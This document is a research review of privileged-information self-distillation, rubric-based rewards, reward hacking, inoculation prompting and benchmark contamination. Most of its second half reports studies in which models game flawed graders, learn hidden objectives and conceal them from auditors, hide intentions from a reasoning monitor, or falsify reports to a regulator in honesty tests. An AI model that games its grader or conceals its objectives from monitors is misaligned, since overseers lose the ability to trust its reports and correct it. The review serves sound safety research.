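One check is to train with a teacher that has no hidden information and see how much of the benefit remains. Zhang, Chow and colleagues did this in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (September 2026). They collected 5,319 mathematics problems and wrote six versions of the hidden text for each, from the answer alone (about 13 tokens) to the complete reasoning (about 4,900). Every version gave the same answer, so the comparison isolated the effect of the explanation.

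If the teacher were an exact copy of the student with no extra text, it would predict the same tokens, and the student could learn nothing from it. Some models can either answer directly or "think" first by writing out long reasoning. In these experiments, the student wrote short direct answers during training while the teacher scored them in thinking mode, so the two differed even without hidden text. All the results below come from tests in thinking mode, without any hidden text. They show how many points Qwen3-1.7B gained over the untrained model on problems like those in training (after 100 steps) and on three outside competitions (after 50 steps).

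| Teacher's hidden text | Similar problems | Outside competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| The answer to a different problem | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Correct answer only | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| Polished solution | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| Complete reasoning | +2.4 | +2.3 |

Most of the improvement required no hidden information. Showing the teacher the polished solution added 1.3 points on similar problems, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Showing it the complete reasoning, which revealed the most, had no clear advantage over showing it only the answer. This weakens the case for showing the teacher a solution, since developers may be risking leakage for very little benefit.

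The content of the hidden text still made some difference. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues replaced the polished solution with one from another problem, accuracy was about two points lower, though this result came from a single training run. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added two points after 50 steps, but by step 100 every version of that model they tested was worse than before training.

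Another experiment gives more support to the worry about leakage. Zhang, Chow and colleagues kept the same problems and hidden texts but let the student think during training as well. After 50 steps, the gains had become losses, whether the hidden text was the bare answer, the polished solution or the complete reasoning. SmolLM3-3B also got worse with the complete reasoning.

With both models in thinking mode, the teacher initially differed from the student mainly in having the hidden text. Training helped when the teacher also differed in mode and hurt when its advantage came mainly from the hidden text, as we would expect if the hidden text caused the harm. But the responses also became much longer, and the loss still covered only their first 1,024 tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Extending the loss to 4,096 tokens, or spreading it across the response, made no clear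 difference at any matched checkpoint.

These experiments measured accuracy and did not count citations of a hidden solution, but they did examine a less obvious form of leakage, which affects words such as "wait", "but" and "check". A teacher that is given the answer has less need to reconsider, so it assigns these words a lower probability. A student that copies this confidence may stop checking its work when it most needs to. All six hidden texts lowered the probability of such words, both where training helped and where it hurt. Removing the words from the loss changed neither accuracy nor their frequency by much. Reduced hesitation may be part of the problem, but it doesn't explain the results on its own.

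### Hidden actions and hidden criteria

Hidden information is clearly useful in some tasks. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and handle customer requests. The teacher's hidden text recorded a much larger model's actions but not its reasoning. In one example, the larger model looks up a customer's ID from an email address, then uses the ID to find an order.

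They rewarded the student for completing the task and penalised it for diverging from the teacher. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B completed 37.5% of the travel tasks, compared with 27.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 27.3% of the customer-service tasks, compared with 23.9%. Yang, Qin and colleagues found the opposite, with GRPO and OPSD combined scoring a point lower than GRPO alone. The type of hidden information may explain some of the difference. An agent can look up a customer's ID, but a student working on a hard mathematics problem cannot look up the solution.

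Penaloza and colleagues noticed that student and teacher consistently diverged very strongly on a few words referring to the hidden text, such as "hint". We would expect this if the teacher's wording reveals that it has extra information. They added a penalty for using such words, but it made little difference to final performance, so the wording apparently wasn't what limited these agents. We can infer little from this about how often the students mentioned a hint, or whether they relied on hidden information without mentioning it.

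More detail in the teacher's hidden text usually helped. A complete record of the larger model's actions gave both Qwen3 models their best results on the travel tasks. On the customer service tasks, however, it gave Qwen3-8B the worst result of the three kinds of hidden text tested and the largest divergence between student and teacher. Qwen3-4B improved on the tasks it trained for but got worse on unfamiliar search tasks.

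The hidden text in *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to a rubric. The model reads summaries of five to seven related papers and proposes a research idea. The hidden text describes how a real, later paper built on that work and lists criteria that a good proposal should meet. Some criteria are general, such as having a coherent plan, while others come directly from the later paper's solution.

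For self-distillation, the model wrote proposals with the hidden text in its context and then trained on them without it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave the model a persona in its instructions to stop it from revealing the text in its reasoning. On 924 more recent papers, Qwen3-8B met 16.3% of the criteria after this training, up from 10.9%. Models trained only on natural-science papers also improved on this machine-learning test, which suggests they learned something about combining papers and not just the contents of particular rubrics. These scores measure the quality of the proposals, so they don't show whether the persona prevented leakage.

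Reinforcement learning did even better, at 24.6%, with only the judge using the criteria. The policy had no informed teacher to imitate, so nothing could leak from one, but the policy could still learn to exploit the judge.

Telling the teacher not to mention the rubric does not reliably keep such mentions out of the student's output. Wang, Shi and colleagues gave their teacher this instruction, yet their student's output still included claims of meeting "the rubric criteria". The teacher was probably not the only cause, but this is the closest example in rubric-based training to a mathematics student that cites an imaginary solution.

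### Which hidden information is safest

Robotics researchers encountered this problem well before language model researchers did. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of self-distillation in mathematics, adopts a criterion from robotics that hidden information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the information it will have when it is used.

In one robotics study, a driving agent learned with access to the exact position of everything on the road, and a second agent with only a camera learned to imitate it. This worked because the camera also shows where the other cars are. Imitation fails when the teacher acts on something the student cannot perceive, a problem called the imitation gap.

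Suppose a robot faces two closed doors and only the teacher knows which one leads outside. The teacher walks straight to that door. A student that imitates it will choose each door half the time, like the student that gives "Let" a probability of 0.5. It will never learn to open a door and look, because the teacher never needed to. Similarly, a medical teacher whose hidden text gives a feverish child's age as eight weeks will send the parent straight to a doctor. The student, which can't see the age, should learn to ask for it, but the teacher gives it no example of asking.

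Robert and Qader use this criterion to rank the kinds of hidden information, roughly from riskiest to safest. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which a stronger model taught a weaker one.

| Teacher's hidden text | Can the student reconstruct it? | Evidence in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | No | Harmful with a stronger teacher, little effect in self-distillation |
| Worked solution | No | Accuracy up to 17% lower, in relative terms, on thinking models |
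| First half of the reasoning | Partly | Over 20% fewer learned shortcuts |
| Plan or hints | Yes | 71.3 with a stronger teacher, against 63.0 with no hidden text |
| Corrections to the student's own errors | Yes | 5.3 points better than a worked solution |
| Rubric | Yes | More varied responses, little gain in accuracy |
| Error messages from running code | Yes | 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO |

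Robert and Qader warn that this ranking is only partly supported. The results of Zhang, Chow and colleagues complicate it, because a bare answer and complete reasoning produced almost the same gain on similar problems, and a polished solution did slightly better than either. In their experiments, the student's way of responding mattered more than the choice of hidden text.

The review also shows how an accuracy test could miss leakage. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, self-distillation raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become slightly more reliable but much less varied. A likely reason is that the teacher saw one correct solution at a time, usually a common one, and did little to reinforce rarer methods that would also have worked.

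Developers who want to use a worked solution anyway can limit how far the student follows it. One method in the review compares a teacher that has only the first half of the reasoning with a teacher that has the full solution. The student's target is

target = half-solution teacher + 0.6 × (full-solution teacher − half-solution teacher)

so the student follows only 60% of the change that comes from seeing the rest. Another method shows a teacher the answer without the problem, to estimate which predictions come from the answer alone, and removes that part from the target.

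The "yes" for rubrics in the table is too generous if it covers every rubric. A student could probably infer that a response about fever should list warning signs. It is much less likely to infer most of the criteria for the vitamin B1 question, and the rubric that gives the correct dose of sodium bicarbonate is a worked solution in list form, just as hard to reconstruct as any other. Developers who want the safer kind of rubric could keep the criteria that the student can at least sometimes predict from the prompt and leave the rest to the judge.

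In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, the rubric writer works from the question alone, so in principle the student has everything it needs to infer the criteria. GRASP, a personalisation method, shows that hidden text can be specific and still useful if the student can infer it from other information, in this case the user's past questions.

The theorem applies to rubrics as much as to mathematics, but the problem is probably smaller with rubrics. Many different responses can satisfy a rubric, so having one restricts a teacher's output less than having a solution does. RGSD's gains on medical and science prompts also show that a rubric can help even when it is the only difference between teacher and student. In mathematics, thinking models got worse when the teacher's hidden information was the only difference. However, RGSD avoided training on its thinking models' reasoning, where leakage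 would be most likely to appear.

The models that Zheng and colleagues trained with rubrics by distillation alone peaked early and then declined, a warning sign also seen in mathematics. Leakage could explain this, but so could a fixed teacher that had nothing more to teach or a student that had overfit to the style of its training rubrics. An easy first step toward telling these explanations apart would be to count how often such a student mentions criteria it never saw, at several points in training.

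## Whether knowledge of the criteria teaches a model to game its grader

Suppose a model has access to its grader's criteria, and one of them requires an answer to a parent about a child's fever to list the warning signs. The model can list them, which meets the criterion and helps the parent. It can instead exploit a lenient judge by writing only "watch for warning signs". It can also acquire a general habit of pleasing graders, and might then stop advising parents to see a doctor if it learned that graders disliked such advice.

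All of these raise the score, so you can't tell from a higher score which has happened. Researchers don't seem to have counted exploits by a policy that can see its rubric, so most of the evidence comes from short writing tasks, coding problems and documents about fictional graders.

### Prompts that reveal a flawed metric

School of Reward Hacks (Taylor et al., 2025) is a dataset of 1,073 short tasks of 35 kinds, including 100 coding tasks. Each prompt describes the task and how the answer will be scored, and the scoring method has an easily exploited flaw. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a thank-you note whose score depends on how many phrases like "grateful" it contains.

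Taylor and colleagues trained models on answers that exploited these flaws. The tasks were harmless, but the models became misaligned elsewhere, which is known as emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found the same effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data. They asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and a judge rated a noticeable share of the answers as misaligned.

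Training on a control dataset, with very similar examples but no exploits, did not have this effect, so the harm seems to come from practice at exploiting the metric rather than from reading about it. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy writes its own answers, and a flawed metric rewards the ones that exploit it. It therefore matters a great deal whether a model would write such answers without being trained to.

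In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B 309 of the text tasks without first training it to hack. A judge found that 42% of its answers exploited the metric. Some of these may be honest attempts to follow instructions, since a user who explains that the score depends on phrases like "grateful" has arguably asked for a note full of them.

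Meek and colleagues then tried to reduce the hacking by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. They compared its activations when it decided to hack a coding test and when it declined, then pushed the activations away from the hacking direction. They also trained a second direction to make sentences such as "I should not cheat here" more likely.

| Change to the activations | Exploits the metric | Honest and complete | Degenerate output |
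|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Away from the coding-hack direction | 28% | 72% | 1% |
| Trained direction, weaker push | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Trained direction, stronger push | 6% | 83% | 11% |

Both directions came from coding transcripts, yet they changed how the model wrote thank-you notes and other text. This suggests that hacking in code and hacking in prose have something in common inside the model, as we would expect if hacking were a general habit.

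Results from Khursheed and colleagues suggest a narrower habit. They trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacks. The model's hack rate on a set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%, but its rate on School of Reward Hacks, where it already hacked often, rose only slightly.

They also trained versions of the model to follow a written constitution that included the rule "Never Game an Evaluation". On School of Reward Hacks, these versions hacked about half as often as the original model, even after both had been trained with rewards for hacking. On the coding problems, where hacking was rewarded, they still learned to hack. Rewarding them for following the constitution during the same training made no difference there.

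### A model taught its graders' mistakes

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately created a model with the general habit. They invented 52 mistakes supposedly made by reward models, which imitate human ratings and do much the same job as a judge. The invented mistakes include overrating recipes that contain chocolate and penalising responses that recommend seeing a doctor.

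The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was trained in two stages. It first trained on synthetic articles, abstracts and memos that presented all 52 mistakes as the findings of a real study. Supervised examples and reinforcement learning then taught it to exploit 47 of them, but nothing in this second stage rewarded it for exploiting the other five.

For each mistake, Marks and colleagues calculated how often the model exploited it when it could have. If the model wrote 20 recipes and put chocolate in eight, for example, the rate would be 40%. The table shows the results for the five mistakes that the second stage left out.

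| Training | How often the model exploited them |
|---|---|
| None | Starting level |
| Documents only | About the same |
| Documents, then rewards | Substantially more |
| Rewards only | Substantially less than with both |

Knowing about the mistakes had almost no effect until training rewarded the model for exploiting some of them. It then began to exploit others it had only read about. Marks and colleagues found much the same when they left each of two other sets of five mistakes out of this training.

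They also tested mistakes that the model first learned about from its prompt. The prompt contained several news articles and a question about one on solar panels. Another article reported that reward models overrate code blocks. The trained model sometimes answered with a pointless code block. Because it might have been suggestible, they subtracted the rate at which it followed the supposed tastes of other groups, such as mathematicians. The difference was near zero before the second stage and rose during it.

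This comes very close to what opponents of disclosure fear, since a passing remark about a grader changed the answer to an unrelated question. But the researchers designed the training to produce this habit, and it rewarded only behaviours that the documents had described as grader mistakes. Most rubric criteria describe things users want. Rewarding a policy for meeting such criteria may not have the same effect, and this experiment didn't test that. A policy that knows its judge's mistakes as well as the criteria is more worrying, and it could learn those mistakes if the judge's instructions leaked.

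### Instilling opposite beliefs about the grader

Models may also develop this habit during ordinary training. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a way to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They call the habit reward-seeking and define a reward-seeker as a model that changes what it does when its beliefs about the grader change. In one example, a late training checkpoint answered "4" when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of metadata in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones.

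Examples like this are a poor basis for measurement, because a model may distrust what it reads in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore instil beliefs by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents, much as Marks and colleagues did. They make two copies of the model and teach them opposite facts. One copy learns that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. Then

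grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. That 50-point gap means the model tends to follow the grader over users. If the documents had only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero. If the model followed users instead, the gap would be negative. Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and a fictional EU regulation.

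They applied the method to several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later checkpoints. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the regulation, the gap stayed small. This makes it less likely that the grader gap grew only because later checkpoints learned more from the documents or had become more obedient to everyone.

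The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor it would not use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or task completion, while the early checkpoint behaved about the same under either belief. A model like the late checkpoint could do well on an honesty test only because it had guessed what the test rewarded.

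Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly showed a much smaller change. The researchers also trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please.

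Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can learn a single reward hack, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well if it predicts that good behaviour will be rewarded. A model can also reason about its grader, which OpenAI calls metagaming, and then disregard what the grader would reward.

The study did not test rubric-based training, and the o3 results come from one training run, but they suggest that the effect of a leaked rubric depends on when in training the model gets it. An early checkpoint might treat the criteria as information about the task, while a late one might put them ahead of the user's request. MeRF is somewhat reassuring because its policy learned to ignore false scoring rules once the rewards contradicted them.

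### Telling the model not to mention the criteria

Some developers who show a model its grading criteria also tell it not to mention them. RuscaRL's template forbids the policy from revealing that it has seen the criteria and describes doing so as cheating. RGSD and the prompt Mahmoud and colleagues use for their self-internalization gap contain milder instructions of the same kind.

These instructions matter in practice because RuscaRL uses the response as training text for a prompt that contains no criteria. If the response began "To satisfy the criterion about young babies", the policy would learn to cite criteria it had not been given. The self-internalization gap compares a response's probability with and without the rubric, so such a phrase would distort the gap even if the policy already knew the medical content.

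These instructions ask a model to use some information and hide that it did so. With enough practice, the model might learn to conceal what influences its answers in general. This would be a particular problem with grading, because overseers need to know when a model is writing for the grader instead of the user.

The details of the training make this less likely than it sounds. RuscaRL's update leaves out both the criteria and the instruction to hide them, so it doesn't directly reinforce obeying that instruction. In RGSD, only the frozen teacher receives the instruction. The risk is greater for methods that keep both the criteria and the instruction in the prompt during the update.

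It is also greater for policies that write out their reasoning, if the instruction covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Without that instruction, a monitor could see which criteria the policy was using and why. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to hide its intentions.

No published experiment seems to have measured whether instructions in rubric prompts make a model less open about what influences its answers. A fairly simple test would be to train two copies of a policy, only one of them with such instructions, then put a rubric in each copy's context and ask what influenced its answer.

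The nearest evidence comes from Marks and colleagues, who wanted their model not to reveal its objective. At first, it sometimes did so when asked to explain its behaviour. They therefore made one of the 52 fictional mistakes a claim that reward models give extremely low scores to responses that acknowledge the influence of such mistakes. They also used reinforcement learning on questions designed to make the model reveal its objective.

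Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its training data found the cause in 1.5 to 31 researcher-hours. The fourth could only chat with the model and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours, having identified less than 15% of the behaviours. The model's secrecy was still incomplete, since one of the successful teams got it to mention reward models and the fictional study by writing the opening words of its replies.

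This shows that training can teach a model to hide its interest in a grader. It is weak evidence about rubric templates, because Marks and colleagues directly rewarded secrecy, while the templates are mainly meant to keep stray references out of a response.

### Permitting the exploit

Instructions in a training prompt can also limit what a model learns from bad behaviour. In inoculation prompting, developers use the training prompt to request or permit an unwanted behaviour, then remove that instruction after training. Two groups introduced the method under this name in October 2025.

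Tan and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model would normally learn both habits from these answers. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less in general. Suppose a model would exploit a flawed test with probability 0.05 given an ordinary prompt, and with probability 0.8 given a prompt that asks it to. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push toward a choice is proportional to one minus its current probability, so the push toward the exploit is 0.95 with the ordinary prompt but only 0.2 with the request. The request also gives the model an obvious reason for the exploit, so the model may learn to exploit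 tests only when asked.

Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts in the School of Reward Hacks dataset and removed it for testing, which substantially reduced misaligned answers. The dataset's prompts already disclose how the grading works, so disclosure alone had not given the model an innocent explanation for the exploits.

The model still exploited metrics in tasks like those it had trained on, but it hacked much less on more realistic coding prompts. The first finding needs some caution because it isn't clear exactly what the judge measured. The grading instructions printed in the paper for that test are about security vulnerabilities in code, probably because of a copying mistake.

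In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B only on programming solutions that passed the one visible test but did not solve the problem. Adding an instruction to write this kind of solution during training made the model hack less and solve more problems correctly once the instruction was removed. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

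These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates fixed answers. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which is closer to rubric-based training, to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompts included hints about how to exploit the tests whether or not they gave permission to do so, so the experiment separates knowledge of an exploit from permission to use it.

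Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misalignment, including tests in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across separate training runs. When the prompt added that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still learned to hack, but they were about as misaligned as models that had never learned to.

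They then tried giving the model permission to hack before reinforcement learning began, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training environments. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended this view in debate. After it learned to hack, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than every run without the documents. A model's stated approval of an exploit therefore does not guarantee that the exploit won't spread to other behavior.

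This result also raises a question about Højmark and colleagues' method, which uses the same kind of document to instill beliefs. Jose and Stastny had trouble only when the documents had to override an association the model already had. Their documents could create a new association, between reward hacking and a particular style of moral reasoning, that influenced later training. A fictional grader's taste in Python code is new to the model, so Højmark and colleagues' method is probably less vulnerable to this problem.

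### Where inoculation fails

Evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed even in reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny followed earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found it the most reliable of the remedies they tried. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer was always correct, which taught it to agree with users. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. In general, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. But none of the instructions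 made Qwen-2-7B hack before training, and they still protected it, so Tan and colleagues' explanation can't be complete.

Some models won't follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Developers also need to know which behaviour to name. This is difficult in rubric-based training because the policy may find a weakness in the judge that nobody has noticed.

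The model can also still use the exploit when asked. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduced leakage into ordinary use by leaving a small, clean part of the data without the inoculation prompt, but the model still misbehaved on request. The effect of inoculation can also depend on the prompt's format, although *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that inoculation prompting held up better than the alternatives when the researchers added formatting instructions to every question.

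Inoculation prompting keeps its prompt in place during the update, so that the behaviour remains tied to the prompt. RuscaRL does the opposite and removes the criteria from the prompt before the update, so that the behaviour carries over to ordinary use. A developer wants this if the policy has learned to warn parents about fever in young babies. But if the policy earned credit by exploiting a loosely worded criterion, the exploit would carry over too, and the prompt used in the update would contain no criteria to explain it.

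Keeping the rubric in the prompt during training might confine such exploits to prompts that include it, but Zhou and colleagues' low scores with a permanently visible rubric suggest that much of the useful learning would be confined too. Developers might do better to remove sensible criteria from the prompt before the update and keep explicit permission for known exploits. None of these inoculation experiments used a rubric as the reward, so this suggestion still needs testing.

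## How leaked criteria and answers inflate test scores

Help with a test can inflate a model's score if the model won't have that help in use, even if it has no habit of pleasing graders. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that prior access counts as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score through something other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

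There are four main routes. The test prompt may include the rubric, the model's training data may include published rubrics or answers, the same people may have written the training and test rubrics, or an agent may find the answers during the test. A simple formula gives the size of the effect in each case:

inflation = (share of questions affected) × (average points gained on an affected question)

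If an agent finds the rubrics for 10% of the questions and each rubric adds 45 points to its score on that question, its average score rises by 4.5 points. A model that gains 4.5 points on every question because it knows the rubric writers' habits gets the same average increase. Even a very common leak can add almost nothing if the model would have answered correctly without it.

### The rubric is in the test prompt

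This route has the largest measured effect. The conditioning gap in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments was 31 to 46 points.

A rubric-conditioned score is still useful if users will also supply the grading criteria. For example, a hospital that gives its chatbot a checklist for discharge letters would want to know how well the chatbot follows it. If users don't supply criteria, the score greatly overstates the quality of the answers they will get.

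Partial disclosure is harder to classify. A developer might add "always list the warning signs" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. If users get the same prompt, the score fairly measures the product, though not the model alone. The score is inflated if the developer uses that prompt only for the test.

### Rubrics and answers in the training data

The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers used for more than a year to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set, and it advised others to do the same.

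OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5 had the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much of them.

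This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added. The nearest thing to an estimate is the 31 problems, 6.2% of the benchmark, that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a statement that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI did not establish that the model solved all 31 from memory, and memory may also have helped with easier problems. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure is plausible, but goes beyond what it measured.

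The example also shows how leaks and unfair criteria can make each other worse. When a requirement is impossible to guess, a model that has seen the answer gains an advantage over one that hasn't. The same would happen with the science rubric that requires the exact term "chelate ring". Meeting many such criteria from the prompt alone is fairly good evidence of a leak.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the problems were broken. Some tests required details that the problems didn't state, and others were so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

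A deliberate leak makes the effect easier to measure. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets and tested it on six mathematics and science benchmarks. The table shows the average and two of the individual scores.

| Training data | Six-test average | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5 | 21.7 | 77.5 |
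| 10,000 clean examples, plus all six tests three times over | 53.3 | 40.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2 | 60.0 | 92.5 |

The leak added 10.8 points on average but nothing on AMC 2023, and the model still failed most of the AIME questions after training on them three times. Training on the largest clean dataset produced a higher average score than the leak did, so a high score is not evidence of contamination, and a modest score doesn't rule it out.

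No similar experiment seems to exist for a rubric benchmark such as HealthBench, whose questions and rubrics are public. The effect could approach the conditioning gap if a model remembered every criterion, but it would probably be much smaller in practice, because a model that has seen a rubric in training may recall only parts of it.

### New questions from the same rubric writers

Developers often guard against memorisation by setting aside some of a benchmark's questions for testing. Zhou and colleagues did this with RuscaRL, training on 4,500 HealthBench questions and testing on the other 500. But physicians working on the same project wrote the rubrics for both sets. If those physicians usually favour responses that ask for missing details or include a particular kind of warning, the policy can learn to write such responses, which will earn credit on the test questions too.

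Angulo and colleagues call this kind of problem distributional contamination, in which the items are new but their pattern is familiar. Keeping the test private doesn't prevent it. In their classification, privacy prevents only the most direct of five kinds of contamination, in which the test items themselves enter the training data.

RuscaRL's gains varied widely between medical tests. LLMEval-Med has open-ended questions from different authors, while MedQA and MedMCQA are multiple-choice exams. The table shows the gain in points over the untrained model.

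| Model | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.0 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.5 | 16.1 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16.3 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 14.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average of seven instruction-tuned models | 24.2 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

After training, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 61.1 on HealthBench-500, slightly above the 59.8 of OpenAI's o3. It still trailed o3 by about 6 points on LLMEval-Med, 11 on MedQA and 13 on MedMCQA. The HealthBench-500 result alone is therefore a very misleading comparison of the two models in medicine.

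Inflation does not necessarily explain the whole difference between 24.2 and 0.5. Rubric training mainly teaches a model what to include in a response, while a multiple-choice exam tests whether it knows the right answer. A model could become much better at advising parents without learning any new medicine. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point and say they included the exams only to check that training carried over to other kinds of task.

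LLMEval-Med is a better comparison because it also requires written answers. The average gain on it was about a third of the HealthBench gain. Some of the shortfall may come from higher starting scores, which left less room to improve. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training recovered 43% of the missing points on HealthBench-500 and 33% on LLMEval-Med, not a large difference. For the 30B model, the figures were 27% and 6%.

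The policy also learned some things that apply beyond the habits of HealthBench's physicians. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on the health questions, its score on WritingBench rose by 10.6 points, almost as much as after training on writing. WritingBench has different authors, and a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the responses. But the same training lowered scores by 2.3 points on a creative writing test and by 3.0 on a test of following precise instructions. The policy may have learned to be thorough, which many graders like, and become slightly worse at other things.

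Shared rubric authorship inflates the gains of any policy trained on HealthBench, whether or not the policy sees the rubric. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hidden-rubric training also raised scores much more on HealthBench-500 than on LLMEval-Med. RuscaRL's lead over hidden-rubric training was larger on LLMEval-Med (8.8 points) than on HealthBench-500 (4.4), so familiarity with the rubric writers can't easily explain that lead. With the 30B model, however, RuscaRL led by 7.8 points on HealthBench-500 and by only 1.2 on LLMEval-Med.

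*InfiMed-ORBIT* is a less obvious case of the same problem. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on medical conversations from datasets other than HealthBench, but a language model wrote the rubric for each conversation using similar cases and criteria from HealthBench as examples. It tested the trained model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult HealthBench questions, none of which were used as examples. The score rose from 7.0 to 27.5 with about 2,000 training conversations, and to 37.3 with 28,000.

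A smaller experiment in *InfiMed-ORBIT* gives a rough idea of how much the HealthBench examples mattered. The untrained model scored 7.2. Training raised this to 17.9 when the rubric writer had the examples and to 10.7 when it didn't, so about two thirds of the gain depended on them. *InfiMed-ORBIT* attributes the difference to quality, since the rubrics written with examples were more specific to each case and much less repetitive. That is probably part of the explanation, but those rubrics were also modelled on the test's own, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Using equally good examples from physicians unrelated to HealthBench would have separated them.

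With the largest training set, the completeness score rose from 0.8 to 48.9, but the communication quality score fell from 57.5 to 42.1.

### An agent finds the answers during the test

An agent that can search the web may find a published test while taking it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with six sets of medical questions. Most of their experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches they could inspect step by step. A second model checked whether each page the agent opened contained the answer.

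MedMCQA was the worst affected. The agent found explicit answers to 24% of the questions. It got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the others, so leaving out the questions with leaked answers lowers its accuracy from 87.3% to about 85%. Turning off web search lowered accuracy to 72.5%, but most of that drop does not reflect inflation, because looking up medical information is a legitimate part of the agent's job.

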